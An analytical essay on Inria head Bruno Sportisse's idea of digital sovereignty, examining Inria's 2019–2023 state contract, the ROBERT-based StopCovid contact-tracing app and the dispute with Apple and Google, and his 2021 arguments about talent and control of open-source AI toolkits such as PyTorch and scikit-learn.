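# Bruno Sportisse on digital sovereignty, open source and European AI capability

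## Sportisse, Inria and the French idea of digital sovereignty

Bruno Sportisse is a French applied mathematician who has headed Inria, France's public research institute for digital science and technology, since June 2018. He argues for digital sovereignty, by which he means a society's ability to control how its digital technology develops, including the values and technical standards behind it. He argues that France and Europe stay free to choose only if they can build key software themselves and keep enough of the people who build it. He made this case most fully in 2020 and 2021, first during a dispute over a contact-tracing app and then before parliament. The argument grew out of his earlier career and Inria's history, and in February 2020 the French state wrote much the same aim into a contract.

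### From applied mathematics to the head of Inria

Sportisse trained at the École Polytechnique and took a doctorate in applied mathematics under Bernard Larrouturou, who was running Inria at the time. According to Inria's *Bruno Sportisse*, an undated official biography, he then founded an air pollution laboratory shared by an engineering school, the École des Ponts, and the electricity company EDF. In 2003 he also co-founded an Inria team on data assimilation, the technique of correcting a simulation with real measurements. The laboratory did public research alongside a company, and he later wanted Inria to have more arrangements of this kind.

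From 2008 to 2012 he directed technology transfer at Inria, which means getting research results into companies. Then he went into government, as an adviser to the research minister Geneviève Fioraso and, from 2013, as deputy chief of staff to Fleur Pellerin, the minister for the digital economy. ERCIM News, the magazine of a European consortium of computing institutes, credits him with leading the innovation programme that launched French Tech, a state initiative to support and promote start-ups. (The wording is nearly identical to that of Inria's biography, so this is probably the institute's own account of his role.)

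In 2014 he left for business, becoming executive vice president of Thuasne, a mid-sized medical technology company. In 2016 he co-founded Skopai, a University of Grenoble start-up that worked with AI and language processing. He drew on this experience when he testified to parliament in March 2021. In the hearing record, *Audition ouverte à la presse, de M. Bruno Sportisse* (Assemblée nationale, 2021), he recalled that ten years earlier even senior managers thought of digital technology as a matter of pipes, to be left to the IT department, and had not seen that control of the value chain and of the customer relationship was at stake. He also cited his time at Thuasne when he called the arrival of digital talent in French industry a vital necessity.

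President Emmanuel Macron appointed Sportisse to Inria by decree on 27 June 2018. That year, four ministers also asked him to help design a European innovation agency. His second term began in August 2023. In June 2025 he signed the foreword to Inria's *Rapport annuel 2024* (2025) as chairman and chief executive, and no news of a successor had appeared by December 2026.

### How Inria works

The French state founded Inria in 1967 as part of the Plan Calcul, a programme to give the country its own computer industry. In the 2024 annual report, Sandrine Mazetier, Inria's deputy director for public policy, described the institute's original purpose as strategic autonomy in science and technology. Inria has an obvious interest in this account because it now presents sovereignty as its main mission. But the founding date and the aim of the Plan Calcul support the account, so Sportisse did not have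 to introduce the idea to the institute.

Inria answers to the research and industry ministries. Its teams and offices had 4,742 people at the end of 2022, of whom Inria itself employed 2,805. It spent €260 million that year. These figures come from the *Rapport d’évaluation d’Inria* (2024), which nine outside experts wrote for Hcéres, the French authority that evaluates research bodies.

Inria's basic unit is the project team, a group of fifteen to twenty people with one leader, one research subject and a written four-year roadmap. After four years, outside experts, most of them from abroad, assess the work, and Inria's management renews the team or lets it end. No team may run for more than twelve years. In March 2021 Sportisse counted 220 teams with about 3,500 people, and 90% of the teams were joint ventures with universities. A researcher in an "Inria team" may therefore well be employed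 by a university.

Inria's motto combines scientific excellence and technology transfer, and both are part of a team's job. Its 1994 strategic plan already required every project to have links with applications, particularly in industry. But in 2020 Inria's management and the state agreed that the institute should not sell services that private firms could provide.

Small temporary teams are good at opening a new subject quickly. They are less obviously suited to maintaining software that thousands of outsiders depend on, which can easily outlive the team that wrote it. Hcéres's experts raised related doubts about how teams on neighbouring subjects coordinate and whether the format can gather enough people for a very big problem. Inria has tried to compensate with permanent software engineers and with InriaSoft, a scheme that helps open-source programs reach companies. But a four-year research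 cycle is poorly matched to the upkeep of infrastructure, which matters a good deal for an argument that rests on controlling software over the long run.

### The contract of February 2020

Multi-year contracts with the state set the objectives of French public research bodies and the indicators for judging them. On 18 February 2020 Frédérique Vidal, the research minister, and Cédric O, the junior minister for digital affairs, signed Inria's contract for 2019–2023, more than a year into the period it covered.

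In the French text, Inria must accept that it is a tool of the nation's digital sovereignty and strategic autonomy. The English version, Inria's *Objectives and performance contract 2019-2023* (2020), is milder: Inria "must fulfil its role in ensuring France's strategic autonomy and sovereignty". Sportisse preferred the stronger reading. He told the deputies in 2021 that the contract made Inria the state's *bras armé*, its armed wing, for building sovereignty through research, and added that this was no trivial position for an academic institution to take. He described four lines of action:

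- In science, Inria would concentrate its resources on cybersecurity, trustworthy AI for French industry and quantum computing, along with digital technology for health and sustainable development.
- In industry, it would give priority to French companies, through joint teams, training and start-ups.
- For public policy, it would build software with ministries. One example was Regalia, a pilot project on tools for regulating online platforms, such as algorithms that detect bias in a platform's own closed algorithms.
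- In the regions, it would turn its research centres into centres of the universities that host them.

(The contract itself has a slightly different grouping, with internal organisation among the four priorities and the universities in a chapter of their own. Hcéres follows Sportisse's version.)

The policy was most pointed on industrial partnerships. Inria's long-term agreements were to go first to major French companies, then to others with a record of creating jobs in France and elsewhere in Europe. Hcéres dates the underlying choice to 2018, when Inria decided to favour French industry over close collaboration with US big tech, known in France as GAFAM (Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft). By the time of the evaluation, Inria had signed sixteen strategic agreements with French firms. Individual researchers could still work with the American companies, and one research director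 who divided her time between Inria and Google won a major European science prize. The experts approved of the French orientation but told Inria to think harder about its relations with companies that steer the whole field and attract its best people. The criticism is fair, because declining a partnership with Google does not stop the company from offering jobs to an institute's researchers.

The state attached numbers to all this. The table sets some of the targets that Inria agreed to beside what Hcéres later found.

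| Measure | 2018 | Target | Latest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up projects supported | 11 a year | 100 a year in 2023 | 103 in total, September 2019 to December 2022 |
| Project teams shared with companies | none | 10% of teams in 2023 | 6 of 220 in 2022, about 3% |
| Open-source programs of worldwide impact | 4 | 10 in 2023 | 7 of "major impact" in their field |
| Time needed to create a project team | 22 months (17 in the evaluation) | 4 months from 2020 | 9 months |

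The start-up target is the best known of these. The theory behind it was that software changes a lot between the laboratory and the customer, so a licence or a patent is of little use unless people who understand the code go with it. A start-up moves the people and the software together. Inria and Bpifrance, the public investment bank, had already announced the figure of 100 projects a year as part of a partnership in July 2019, seven months before the contract (*Bpifrance et Inria annoncent un partenariat pour accompagner 100 projets de startups*, 2019). Inria then set up Inria Startup Studio. According to Inria (2023), the studio paid the salaries of up to two founders for a year, gave them a budget of up to €10,000, and provided training and a place in one of the research centres.

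The studio probably missed the target of 100 projects a year by 2023. It supported 103 projects in its first forty months, or about 31 a year, which is nearly three times the 2018 rate but less than a third of the goal. The count stops just before 2023, and the average could hide a rising pace. But Hcéres also reported that the studio had failed to raise the money it needed to speed up, and questioned whether it could last without proper funding. Without new money, the studio is unlikely to have gone from around 30 projects to 100 in a single year. The target also counts supported projects, which may never become companies, let alone successful ones.

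Hcéres was positive overall, calling the results impressive given the pandemic and recommending that the next contract continue the strategy. However, one of the weaknesses it listed was that some staff remained reserved or even distrustful about the contract, including the institute's role in serving digital sovereignty. The state continued to back Inria, whose workforce grew by more than 30% and spending by more than 40% between 2018 and 2024. In December 2024, Inria's board adopted a new contract that runs to 2028. A year later, Inria's poster *La recherche et l'innovation pour la souveraineté numérique* (2025) still presented mastery of digital technology as the mission the state had given the institute.

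### What people mean by digital sovereignty

The contract did not settle what "digital sovereignty" means. A year after the signing, Philippe Latombe, the deputy who led the National Assembly's inquiry into the subject, was still opening every hearing by asking the witness to define it, and he remarked that the inquiry had collected many definitions.

One common legal meaning of digital sovereignty is that European law should govern Europeans' data and companies should obey it. The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, is the usual example. Sportisse accepted this view in 2021 but thought it insufficient, because somebody has to check that companies comply, and that takes technical skill. He gave this as the reason for Inria's partnership with the CNIL, the French privacy regulator.

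Others take digital sovereignty to mean industrial independence, with companies and know-how at home. This is the main sense in Inria's contract, which refers to scientific, technological and industrial leadership.

In a more modest sense, close to what Latombe called strategic or decision-making autonomy, a ministry, hospital or firm has digital sovereignty if it can choose its suppliers and leave them. It doesn't have to buy French products, but it does need a workable alternative and people who can run it. Sportisse had something like this in mind when he asked the deputies what was at stake in choosing a videoconferencing tool such as Zoom.

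A project can achieve one of these aims without achieving the others. A hospital that keeps patient records with an American company under European privacy law may have the legal protection it wants but no practical way to switch providers. A French monopoly would increase industrial independence, but the hospital would still be unable to switch. So when a French official says that a project serves sovereignty, it helps to ask which of these aims it would advance.

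Authoritarian governments also use "digital sovereignty" to justify state control of the internet, and trading partners suspect protectionism. During the Biden presidency, Henri Verdier, then France's ambassador for digital affairs, told the Washington think tank CEPA that the French idea was "about being free on the Internet" and had nothing to do with a state's right to control it. He argued that a people is sovereign only if its state can carry out its decisions, which it cannot do if very large companies are free to ignore its rules. He also denied that the idea was protectionist.

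His answer on state control is good because it ties sovereignty to democratic decisions and does not let a government do as it likes. His answer on protectionism is less convincing. In the same interview, Verdier wanted European champions and saw no need for a single global data market. Inria's contract ranks industrial partners partly by where they create jobs. It also rules out indirect aid to manufacturers, in line with the rules on state subsidies, which limits this preference for home industry but does not remove it. One can defend the preference as necessary to have any alternative to the American suppliers, but it is harder to argue that it involves no protection.

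In March 2021, Sportisse said the term "digital sovereignty" was still rather vague and had pejorative overtones, which he attributed to recent attempts to assert sovereignty that had not really succeeded. He warned that it would amount to chest-beating or an empty concept unless people understood what was at stake in everyday life.

### Open source and open-weight models

Much of Sportisse's argument concerns open source, meaning software whose code anyone may read, use, change and share under a licence. The licence matters for sovereignty because it makes users less dependent on the supplier. If the original developer raises prices, changes direction or goes out of business, users can keep the version they have and pay someone else to maintain it. Inria had about 1,000 programs in 2022 and had licensed 537 of them for distribution, 462 under a free licence and 75 under a proprietary one.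 In the contract, the spread of open-source software that companies can build on counts as economic impact, alongside start-ups. The best-known example is scikit-learn, a machine-learning library developed largely at Inria.

AI models are a more complicated case. A trained model consists mainly of parameters, or weights, which are numbers adjusted during training until the model performs well. Others can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not the developer has published the training data and code. A hospital or ministry can run such a model on its own machines, keep its data in-house and often adapt the model to its needs, and the developer cannot switch off a downloaded copy. Without the training data and code, however, outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch or fully check why it behaves as it does, and someone still has to develop the next version.

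Hcéres reports that Inria considers, under the name of digital autonomy, who is able to maintain software, develop it further and deploy it. This question remains even when the software is fully open source, because a licence gives everyone permission to do these things but doesn't give them the skills.

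## The 2020 contact-tracing app and the dispute with Apple and Google

On 8 April 2020, seven weeks after the French government signed Inria's contract, the health minister Olivier Véran and Cédric O announced that Inria would lead work on a phone app called StopCovid. The country was in its first Covid-19 lockdown, and the app would warn people who had been close to someone who later tested positive. The project was the first practical test of Sportisse's view that a country needs to be able to build key software itself. It was a hard test because the app had to run on phones whose operating systems Apple and Google controlled.

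### How Inria came to lead the project

Inria's work on contact tracing began when a member of Privatics, its privacy research team, started it on their own initiative, according to Roca (2021) in *TousAntiCovid (TAC), ROBERT, DÉSIRÉ et CLÉA*. The team and Inria's management then took it up. Roca belongs to Privatics and helped design the system. The argument for an app was that it could warn people faster than the usual methods, which took three days. Epidemiologists at Oxford had concluded that a delay that long would be too late to stop the virus from spreading.

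The app would rely on proximity tracing, in which phones detect one another by Bluetooth, a short-range radio signal, without recording their location. Through Inria, France joined PEPP-PT, a European project with German, Italian and Swiss teams, so that national apps could share components and work together. But Apple, and to a lesser extent Google, restricted what an app could do with Bluetooth while the phone was on standby, so the teams asked both companies for help.

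On 10 April, Apple and Google announced their own tracing interface. According to Hoang's *StopCovid ou encore ?* (2023), health authorities had half an hour's notice, and the interface replaced the European teams' algorithm, although the teams had only wanted help running it. Hoang took part in these events and is angry about them. He handled digital matters on the government's Covid-19 scientific council and had warned senators that month against an Apple–Google app, as Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Appli de traçage des contacts l'État souhaite garder la main* reported.

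### One bus ride under two designs

On 18 April Inria and AISEC, the cybersecurity institute of Germany's Fraunhofer society, published their protocol, ROBERT. Suppose that Nadia and Paul, who are strangers, sit side by side on a bus for twenty minutes, and that both have the French app. Going by the description in Morio, Esiyok and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Security Analysis of Exposure Notification Systems*, this is what happens:

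1. When Paul sets up the app, his phone registers with a central server. The server gives the phone a permanent pseudonym, keeps an encryption key for it, and sends it batches of temporary identifiers. The phone switches to a new one about every fifteen minutes.
2. On the bus, each phone broadcasts its current identifier and logs the one it receives from the other.
3. Nadia tests positive a few days later and gets a code with her result. If she chooses to enter it, her phone uploads the identifiers it received while she was contagious, including Paul's. It does not upload her own.
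4. The server decrypts Paul's identifier, finds his permanent pseudonym and adds the encounter to his exposure score.
5. Paul's phone regularly asks the server whether his score has passed the threshold. If it has, the app warns him, without telling him who was infected.

Apple and Google supported a decentralised design much like DP-3T, which a group of European researchers had proposed in March. Users don't register. Each phone generates a secret key every day and derives its temporary identifiers from it. In the bus example, Nadia uploads her own daily keys after her test, and the server publishes them for every phone to download. Paul's phone uses the keys to calculate which identifiers Nadia's phone broadcast, finds one of them in its log and calculates his risk itself.

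| | ROBERT | Apple–Google design |
|---|---|---|
| What Nadia's phone uploads | Identifiers received from others | Its own daily keys |
| What the server holds | A pseudonym and exposure record for every user | Keys of infected users who report |
| What Paul's phone learns | Whether he is at risk | The keys of all those users, and whether any match its log |
| Where the risk calculation happens | On the server | On Paul's phone |

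In a footnote, the Académie des sciences' *Traçage numérique* (2020) identified a privacy weakness in each protocol. Anyone with access to ROBERT's server can learn about infected people's social graph, meaning who has met whom. With DP-3T, outsiders can more easily find out who is infected. For example, if Paul's phone recorded the time of each encounter and he met Nadia at 8.10, a match at that time might be enough to identify her as infected. A neighbour could do something similar under ROBERT, but would need a dedicated phone.

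The choice therefore depends partly on whom one fears more. Roca quoted Giles Hogben, a Google privacy engineer, who in October 2020 called the social graph more sensitive than infection status. Sportisse leaned towards the opposite view, asking whether an attack was more likely to come from a democratic state or from a hacker, even a not very clever one.

### Sportisse's argument of 18 April

Sportisse published his own explanation, *« Contact tracing »* (Sportisse, 2020), on the same day as the protocol. Its main political claim is that the health authority should control the transmission model's parameters and the anonymous statistics, and that no private company should, however innovative. These parameters determine, for instance, how close and how long an encounter must be to count as risky. Sportisse wanted the authority to be able to adjust the system because knowledge of the virus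 was changing quickly.

He also argued that each state should choose its own protocol according to its health policy, and that scientists had a responsibility to give states the means to choose. He acknowledged that the decentralised design was a legitimate alternative to ROBERT and that the coming Apple–Google interface would make it easy to run.

Finally, he promised to release the software as open source so that others could inspect and improve it, and so that countries unable to develop such an app could reuse it. Outsiders could inspect it up to a point. When Morio and colleagues found that the ROBERT specification didn't explain how an infected user proves a positive test, they looked for the answer in the published source code. But they could not be sure that the government's server was running the same code.

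He was less fair about the word "centralised", which he thought people used to stigmatise the state. He wrote that arguing over which proposals were centralised was not scientifically rigorous, because they all combined a server with phones. The critics cared about what the server stored, which was an exposure record for every user in one design and a public list of keys in the other.

### Could the state see the lists?

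In the most disputed sentence of his text, Sportisse promised that the design would give nobody, "pas même l'Etat" (not even the state), access to the list of people diagnosed positive or the list of social interactions. The next day, the *Joint Statement on Contact Tracing* (2020) warned that some tracing systems could, through mission creep, allow unprecedented surveillance of society.

Cortier (2021), in *Risques et limites des applications de traçage covid-19*, answered Sportisse's sentence directly. Cortier, a computer scientist at the French research agency CNRS, pointed out that when Nadia uploads her log, her phone's internet address gives the state the technical means to identify her as infected. The state can also find out whom she met. If the app warns Paul, and he or his friends later report an infection, the state can find out whether he kept seeing people after the warning.

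ROBERT had a partial defence. According to *A Survey of COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps* (2020), the phone was to upload identifiers one by one in random order, so that the server could not tell which came from the same person. Cortier described a stronger remedy, in which several independent servers would mix everyone's contacts before passing them on, but said nobody had implemented it.

Sportisse's promise was wrong as he wrote it. The server was not supposed to hold a list of infected people, but the state might still be able to compile one. The Académie des sciences borrowed much of his text almost word for word but softened this sentence, saying that the design would minimise the risk of such access if the server's data were properly protected and their use limited. Sportisse had changed his position by 12 May, when, in a passage that Cortier quotes, he wrote that a centralised approach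 would give an undemocratic state "a very powerful tool for massive surveillance", though such a state would have much more efficient ones. By then the protection rested on French institutions as well as on cryptography. Roca later listed a trustworthy government and audits by the CNIL as preconditions.

The first version of StopCovid uploaded all of a user's contacts, with no filter for distance or duration. The researcher Gaëtan Leurent reported the flaw, and the CNIL issued a public formal notice.

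*ROBERT*, the protocol paper, justified central control partly by arguing that fully decentralised systems had trouble resisting malicious users. Morio and colleagues tested this with software that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks. They found 27 patterns of attack across ROBERT, DP-3T and Germany's app, and their results suggest that ROBERT was more vulnerable to large-scale false warnings. This finding weakens one of the main technical reasons for preferring ROBERT, though they did not examine privacy.

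By August 2020, the seven Inria researchers whom Sportisse had credited with ROBERT had proposed a successor, *DESIRE* (Castelluccia, Bielova and colleagues, 2020), which moved most operations from the server to the phone. It remained experimental, and the French app kept using ROBERT.

### What the app achieved

StopCovid came out on 2 June 2020. By 21 October it had only 2.8 million registrations, about 4% of the population, according to the Ministère des Solidarités et de la Santé's *Rapport d'activité TousAntiCovid* (2022). The next day the government relaunched it as TousAntiCovid and began adding functions that did not use Bluetooth. One produced the certificates people needed to leave home during lockdown, and it helped bring in nearly 900,000 registrations on 1 November alone. Another stored the health pass, which people soon needed to enter many public places.

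By January 2023 people had downloaded the app on 62.9 million devices, a figure that counts some users more than once because they changed phones. But downloads are a poor measure of how much people used the app for tracing. In a survey of 54,466 users in October 2021, 86% named the health pass as one of the two functions they used most, and 13% named Bluetooth tracing.

The number of warnings sent is a better measure. By 22 December 2020, 64,000 users had reported a positive test and the app had sent just over 30,000 alerts, fewer than one for every two reports, according to a government reply published by the Assemblée nationale. Alerts increased greatly later, especially during the Omicron wave. The app had warned more than 4.3 million people by the time the health ministry switched tracing off on 25 January 2023, according to the Direction générale de la santé's *Rapport d'activité TousAntiCovid*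 (2023).

The 2022 report covers 37,117 users who reported a positive test between 10 September and 28 November 2021 and had agreed to share statistics. The app had warned 809 of them, or 2.2%, in the previous two weeks. Over the same months, the health insurance system's human tracers had already identified between 17 and 24% of people who tested positive. The ministry considers the app's figure an underestimate because many users never reported their tests, but the true figure would have to be about eight times as high to match even the bottom of that range.

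It is also unclear how many people got tested after receiving a warning. The ministry's survey found that 55% did, while an ongoing study at the University of Grenoble put the figure at 4.6%. Neither of the ministry's reports estimates how many infections the app prevented. The May 2020 decree had set a deadline of 30 January 2021 for a report but, as Cortier noted, the government removed the deadline that February. The first evaluation came out at the end of 2021.

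Part of the problem was how the app ran on phones. Cortier quotes an article by ten researchers, including Castelluccia and Roca, which says that state-controlled apps such as StopCovid drained the battery and had to run in the foreground, and that these problems could not be resolved. An app that has to stay open on the screen will miss many contacts. The ministry's data also suggest this. In November 2021 a rising share of users who reported an infection had received a warning beforehand, and the ministry thought this was very likely due in part to people opening the app more often to show their health pass.

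### Why other countries did not follow

In mid-April 2020 many European governments seemed likely to build on PEPP-PT. According to the European Science-Media Hub's *Digital tracing, privacy and trust* (2020), many of them were turning to the decentralised approach a month later. Germany, whose researchers had helped write ROBERT, was one of them. SAP and Deutsche Telekom built its Corona-Warn-App on the Apple–Google interface, and Germans could download it from 15 June. Britain also started with a centralised design and later abandoned it.

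The French government kept ROBERT and told deputies that it was better for privacy and public health, according to an Assemblée nationale committee record. Hoang gives sovereignty and governance as the reasons. Roca blames lobbying for France's isolation and complains that France had not heard about a seminar for EU member states on 24 April at which Apple and Google were special guests.

Latombe put the question to Sportisse at the Assemblée nationale hearing in March 2021, adding that he might not want to answer it. Sportisse replied that the technology was Franco-German and that several sovereign governments had preferred other solutions at the time, for many reasons. He said that a health crisis requiring major decisions within days or weeks was a bad setting for such an exercise, and that it was not his place to comment on other countries' choices. He preferred to talk about shared European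 technology plans.

This answer was diplomatic and not very informative. He had been more candid in April 2020, when he wrote that the European partners did not necessarily pay the same attention to technological sovereignty. His answer also left out Apple and Google, although he had said at the same hearing that they largely controlled what phones could do and that France had to reinvest in operating systems. A government that wanted its app to work reliably on an iPhone had a strong reason to accept Apple's design, whatever it thought of ROBERT.

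By refusing, France did gain the kind of control that Sportisse had asked for. Its health authorities changed the definition of a risky contact twice, from under one metre for fifteen minutes at launch to under two metres for five minutes in March 2021. The ministry said the March change had no major effect on the number of warnings. Without Inria's researchers, the state would have had no protocol of its own to choose.

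France controlled the protocol, the server and the thresholds, but not whether phones would keep detecting each other over Bluetooth. Sportisse had seen this danger from the start, and in his April text he described cooperation with the makers of operating systems as an imperative need. The independence he was offering the state therefore already depended on their goodwill. The ministry even considered Apple's and Google's download counts its most reliable source for estimating how many people had the app.

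The two companies were not solely to blame, though, for the app's poor results. Hoang, who has no sympathy for either, says that the apps built on their interface also failed to win over the public. That is too strong, since Morio and colleagues put the users of such apps worldwide in the hundreds of millions. But his explanation is plausible. He says that people saw little benefit in the apps, and few wanted to tell others that they might have infected them or to isolate because of an alert. A French operating system would have fixed the Bluetooth problem, but it would not have made people more willing to use the app.

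## The 2021 case for controlling critical software

By March 2021 Sportisse was making a general argument about the kind of software that had constrained StopCovid. He set it out most fully at his Assemblée nationale hearing on 18 March. He returned to parts of it in April in *Reprendre en main notre destin numérique*, an interview with the Conseil national du numérique, which advises the government on digital matters, and later in a short essay for the Revue Politique et Parlementaire. The essay is undated, but in it he treats the France 2030 investment plan and a Paris summit on 11 and 12 November as current events, so he almost certainly wrote it in autumn 2021.

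### Sovereignty as the power to decide

Sportisse defined digital sovereignty broadly, as control over how a digital society develops. He explained this by asking who decides what, including who controls personal data and who will have access to teaching content and platforms in education.

Sportisse's most developed example was health. Software increasingly helps doctors make diagnoses, so somebody has to define the algorithms and decide at what point they take over part of the doctor's job. He called this an eminently political question that needs public debate. But he thought France could act on the answer only if it had command of the technology and French and European companies were involved.

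The condition about companies is the weaker of the two. France doesn't manufacture all the foreign medicines its doctors prescribe, but it decides which ones they may use. It could similarly require foreign suppliers of medical software to open their products to inspection. The inspectors would need to understand in detail how the software works, which is a good reason to do research and training at home but a weaker reason to insist on European suppliers. A European supplier matters most when foreign ones won't accept France's requirements, as the StopCovid team had found with Bluetooth.

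Latombe, the deputy leading the inquiry, asked whether the state should validate health algorithms as it does medicines. Sportisse widened the question to "trustworthy AI", by which he meant algorithms that have been certified, proved or validated. Because algorithms learn from the available data and change with them, he wanted to certify the whole chain of data and algorithms, including the exchanges between them. He thought this would take tools, trusted third parties, technical standards and a legal framework, but warned that overly rigid rules could prevent innovation. This is sensible but incomplete. He did not say how rigid would be too rigid, or answer Latombe's other question, whether health algorithms needed a law of their own.

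In the April interview he defined sovereignty more personally, as understanding what is going on and having a choice, both individually and collectively. He described people's relationship with digital services as a kind of "voluntary servitude", because the services are intrusive but very practical. Understanding these services would help people choose, but technology companies and governments make many of the choices for them. He concluded that the nation needs the skills to master and develop technologies, and should use those skills.

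The inquiry's final report to the Assemblée nationale named three principles for the state: freedom of choice, technological mastery and reversibility. Sportisse talked a lot about choice and mastery but said almost nothing about reversibility, the ability to reverse a decision and leave a supplier.

### A large supply of skilled people

Sportisse told the deputies that sovereignty required action in two directions, and that everything else depended on the first, a pool of talent. He pictured this pool as a pyramid, with secondary-school pupils who like science and technology at the base. Above them are master's students in computing and applied mathematics, then the graduates who go into research, and at the top the established researchers.

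The pyramid can fail at any level. If too few teenagers choose science, every level above is short of people. If companies hire all the master's graduates, nobody prepares the next generation of technology. If the international technology companies, which Sportisse thought were as strong in research as many countries, take all the researchers, France can no longer compete. He said he did not want to discourage young people from joining companies.

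He started with Chiche! (roughly "I dare you!"), a programme that sends scientists into schools under an agreement Inria had signed with the education ministry about eighteen months earlier. Within three or four years, it aimed to have every pupil in the first year of the *lycée*, at about fifteen, meet a digital scientist or engineer. The programme paid particular attention to girls, who he said were more likely to rule themselves out of these subjects.

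Latombe pointed out that such a policy takes ten to fifteen years, and asked which skills France lacked now and might need to import or teach quickly. Sportisse did not think any specific skill was missing. He saw no point in putting numbers on the need for specialists in AI, cloud computing or robotics, because he found these divisions artificial. He pointed instead to "Choose France", an Inria-led scheme to attract researchers from abroad, and to retraining. Some large software publishers were already retraining physicists, chemists and mechanical engineers as developers, and he wanted to organise such programmes systematically. These measures are reasonable, but without numbers it is hard to tell whether they would be anywhere near enough.

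His view of the brain drain was more unusual, and he acknowledged that not everyone shared it. He was not particularly worried about researchers leaving public institutions for other employers, and he did not want to stop them. He cared about having a constant flow of people coming in, and he considered departures normal, preferably to French companies and then to European ones.

This is in slight tension with his warning, earlier in the same hearing, that France had to stop American and Chinese technology companies from capturing its graduates. The two positions are compatible if enough people arrive to replace those who leave. But a laboratory that loses the one person who understands a piece of software may not recover by hiring three doctoral students, even though its headcount would grow.

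### Why open code is not enough

The second direction was critical infrastructure. Sportisse agreed with the usual emphasis on computing power but added software, which he said people find harder to picture than roads or telescopes. He claimed that whoever controls critical software infrastructure controls the whole value chain, and gave operating systems, AI toolkits and web standards as examples.

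Sportisse wanted France to invest again in operating systems, a field it had largely abandoned. He also wanted the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, to remain open and multilateral and not fall under the control of a handful of companies. Its standards let different systems work together and set minimum levels of security. The W3C had three bases, in Japan, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and in Europe around Inria. Sportisse chaired the European part, so he had a stake in the matter.

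AI toolkits are the most interesting case because the main ones are open source, and anyone may use them free of charge. Sportisse argued that they could still make France dependent:

1. People who work with data and algorithms need a software platform, and a few open-source ones are available worldwide.
2. Developers, training courses and companies gather around each platform and form an ecosystem.
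3. Whoever controls the platform can steer this ecosystem in one direction or another and has access to its pool of skilled people.
4. If France does not keep a leading role in at least one platform, the skills in its companies and the new possibilities of AI will come entirely under others' control.

Sportisse cited Facebook's role in PyTorch and Google's in TensorFlow, two libraries used mainly to build neural networks. He said France was lucky to have Inria's scikit-learn and had to keep supporting it.

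For PyTorch in 2021, the third step was largely right. *Igniting Innovation* (Yue and Nagle, 2025), a study of the project's contribution records, attributes about 71% of all code changes up to 2024 to employees of Meta, formerly Facebook. Meta's management had full control over the project's direction. Because Meta ran its own services on the latest version of the code, only its employees could give final approval to a change, and this was still true in July 2024. Meta's leaders have said publicly that they invested in the technology partly to control its future.

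PyTorch's licence allows anyone who dislikes Meta's decisions to fork it, meaning copy the code and develop it separately, and this is the standard reply to concerns about Meta's control. If Inria forked PyTorch, it would start with all the code but almost none of the people who write it. It would then have to do the development itself or copy Meta's improvements into its own version, which gets harder as the two versions diverge. Students would still learn the original, and chip makers would still test their products on it.

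Forks and borrowed code do work for organisations that can pay enough engineers. Yue and Nagle describe PyTorch as the technical descendant of academic software, including a framework called Torch. Meta could turn open academic code into the leading toolkit because it had the people, which tends to support Sportisse's decision to put talent first.

A company's exposure also depends on how it uses the toolkit. An application developer uses PyTorch's standard commands, which are unlikely to change much, and can keep using the copy it has. A chip maker has to write code that connects its processors to PyTorch's internals, and that work could become worthless if the project's leaders dropped support for those processors. Economists call this risk "hold-up". Sportisse spoke of one company controlling an entire ecosystem, but a French hospital that runs a model on PyTorch is much less exposed than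 a European firm trying to sell a new AI chip.

### What happened when Meta gave up formal control

In September 2022, eighteen months after the hearing, Meta handed PyTorch to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. The code had been open all along and only the governance changed, so Yue and Nagle could study control separately from access. They compared contributions from April 2020 to September 2023.

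Outside companies' participation rose by about 25% and stayed higher, while Meta's fell sharply after a temporary rise. Chip makers accounted for the lasting increase, and application developers and cloud providers contributed at about the same rate as before. This is what one would expect if chip makers had been holding back for fear of Meta's control. The evidence is limited because every PyTorch contributor went through the change at the same time and no group was entirely unaffected. A comparison with TensorFlow was consistent with these results, however. Nagle's laboratory receives money from the Linux Foundation, which had no role in the analysis.

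So Sportisse was right that control matters even when the code is open, but he did not consider that the leader might have a reason to share control. By giving up some of it, Meta got other companies to do more of the work. Rivals have long developed open-source software together. *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects* (Osborne, Daneshyan and colleagues, 2024) examines this mixture of cooperation and competition in PyTorch, TensorFlow and a third AI library.

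The change was still modest for Europe. According to Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022), the first governing board had representatives from AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Meta, Microsoft Azure and Nvidia, all American companies. The board also dealt with business matters and left the original maintainers in charge of the technology. Other members joined later, including the British chip designer Graphcore. The PyTorch Foundation's *The Next Chapter, Together* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the foundation had 33 member organisations and hosted four projects. A product director at Meta was still one of PyTorch's core maintainers.

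The foundation has also started a professional certification programme and an outreach scheme for universities, both areas that Sportisse associated with control of a toolkit. The scheme's first five partners were all American, but the foundation also planned a conference in Paris for April 2026, and European companies can join and seek a say. This is fairly close to the open, multilateral arrangement that Sportisse wanted for web standards, so he should count it as progress even though France doesn't lead the project.

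TensorFlow's history weakens his argument in another way. Google released it in 2015, two years before PyTorch came out, and Google employees wrote most of the code. PyTorch still overtook it, and Yue and Nagle attribute this to PyTorch's ease of use and strong ecosystem. A company that leads a software project can steer users only while they keep using the software. However, the users who left TensorFlow moved to another American company's toolkit, and moving is harder for specialists: only about 3% of the outside companies' contributors worked on both.

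Scikit-learn does not fill this gap. It is mostly for tabular data, such as a bank's customer records, while PyTorch and TensorFlow are for neural networks, the technology behind today's language models. By leading scikit-learn, France keeps skills and influence in a widely used part of machine learning, but has little say over PyTorch.

### American companies as models and partners

Latombe asked Sportisse whether the American companies' innovation and acquisitions were a real threat and how to achieve some balance. Sportisse mainly explained how these companies win. He said the winner in digital technology is the company that builds an ecosystem, usually around software, with a steady supply of skilled people and start-ups. It can then draw on that ecosystem for the tools, talent and start-ups it needs for its next product. He wanted France and Europe to learn to do the same, and cited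 French Tech, the state's start-up initiative, as an early attempt.

He was harsher in the essay, warning of "vassalage" and of a few groups taking control outside any legal framework. He called for regulation backed by state-of-the-art tools, and for coalitions to build alternatives to "non-sovereign" products. But he did not address acquisitions in either the hearing or the essay. This is a serious gap, since a European ecosystem that produces many good start-ups will also give Google or Microsoft more companies worth buying.

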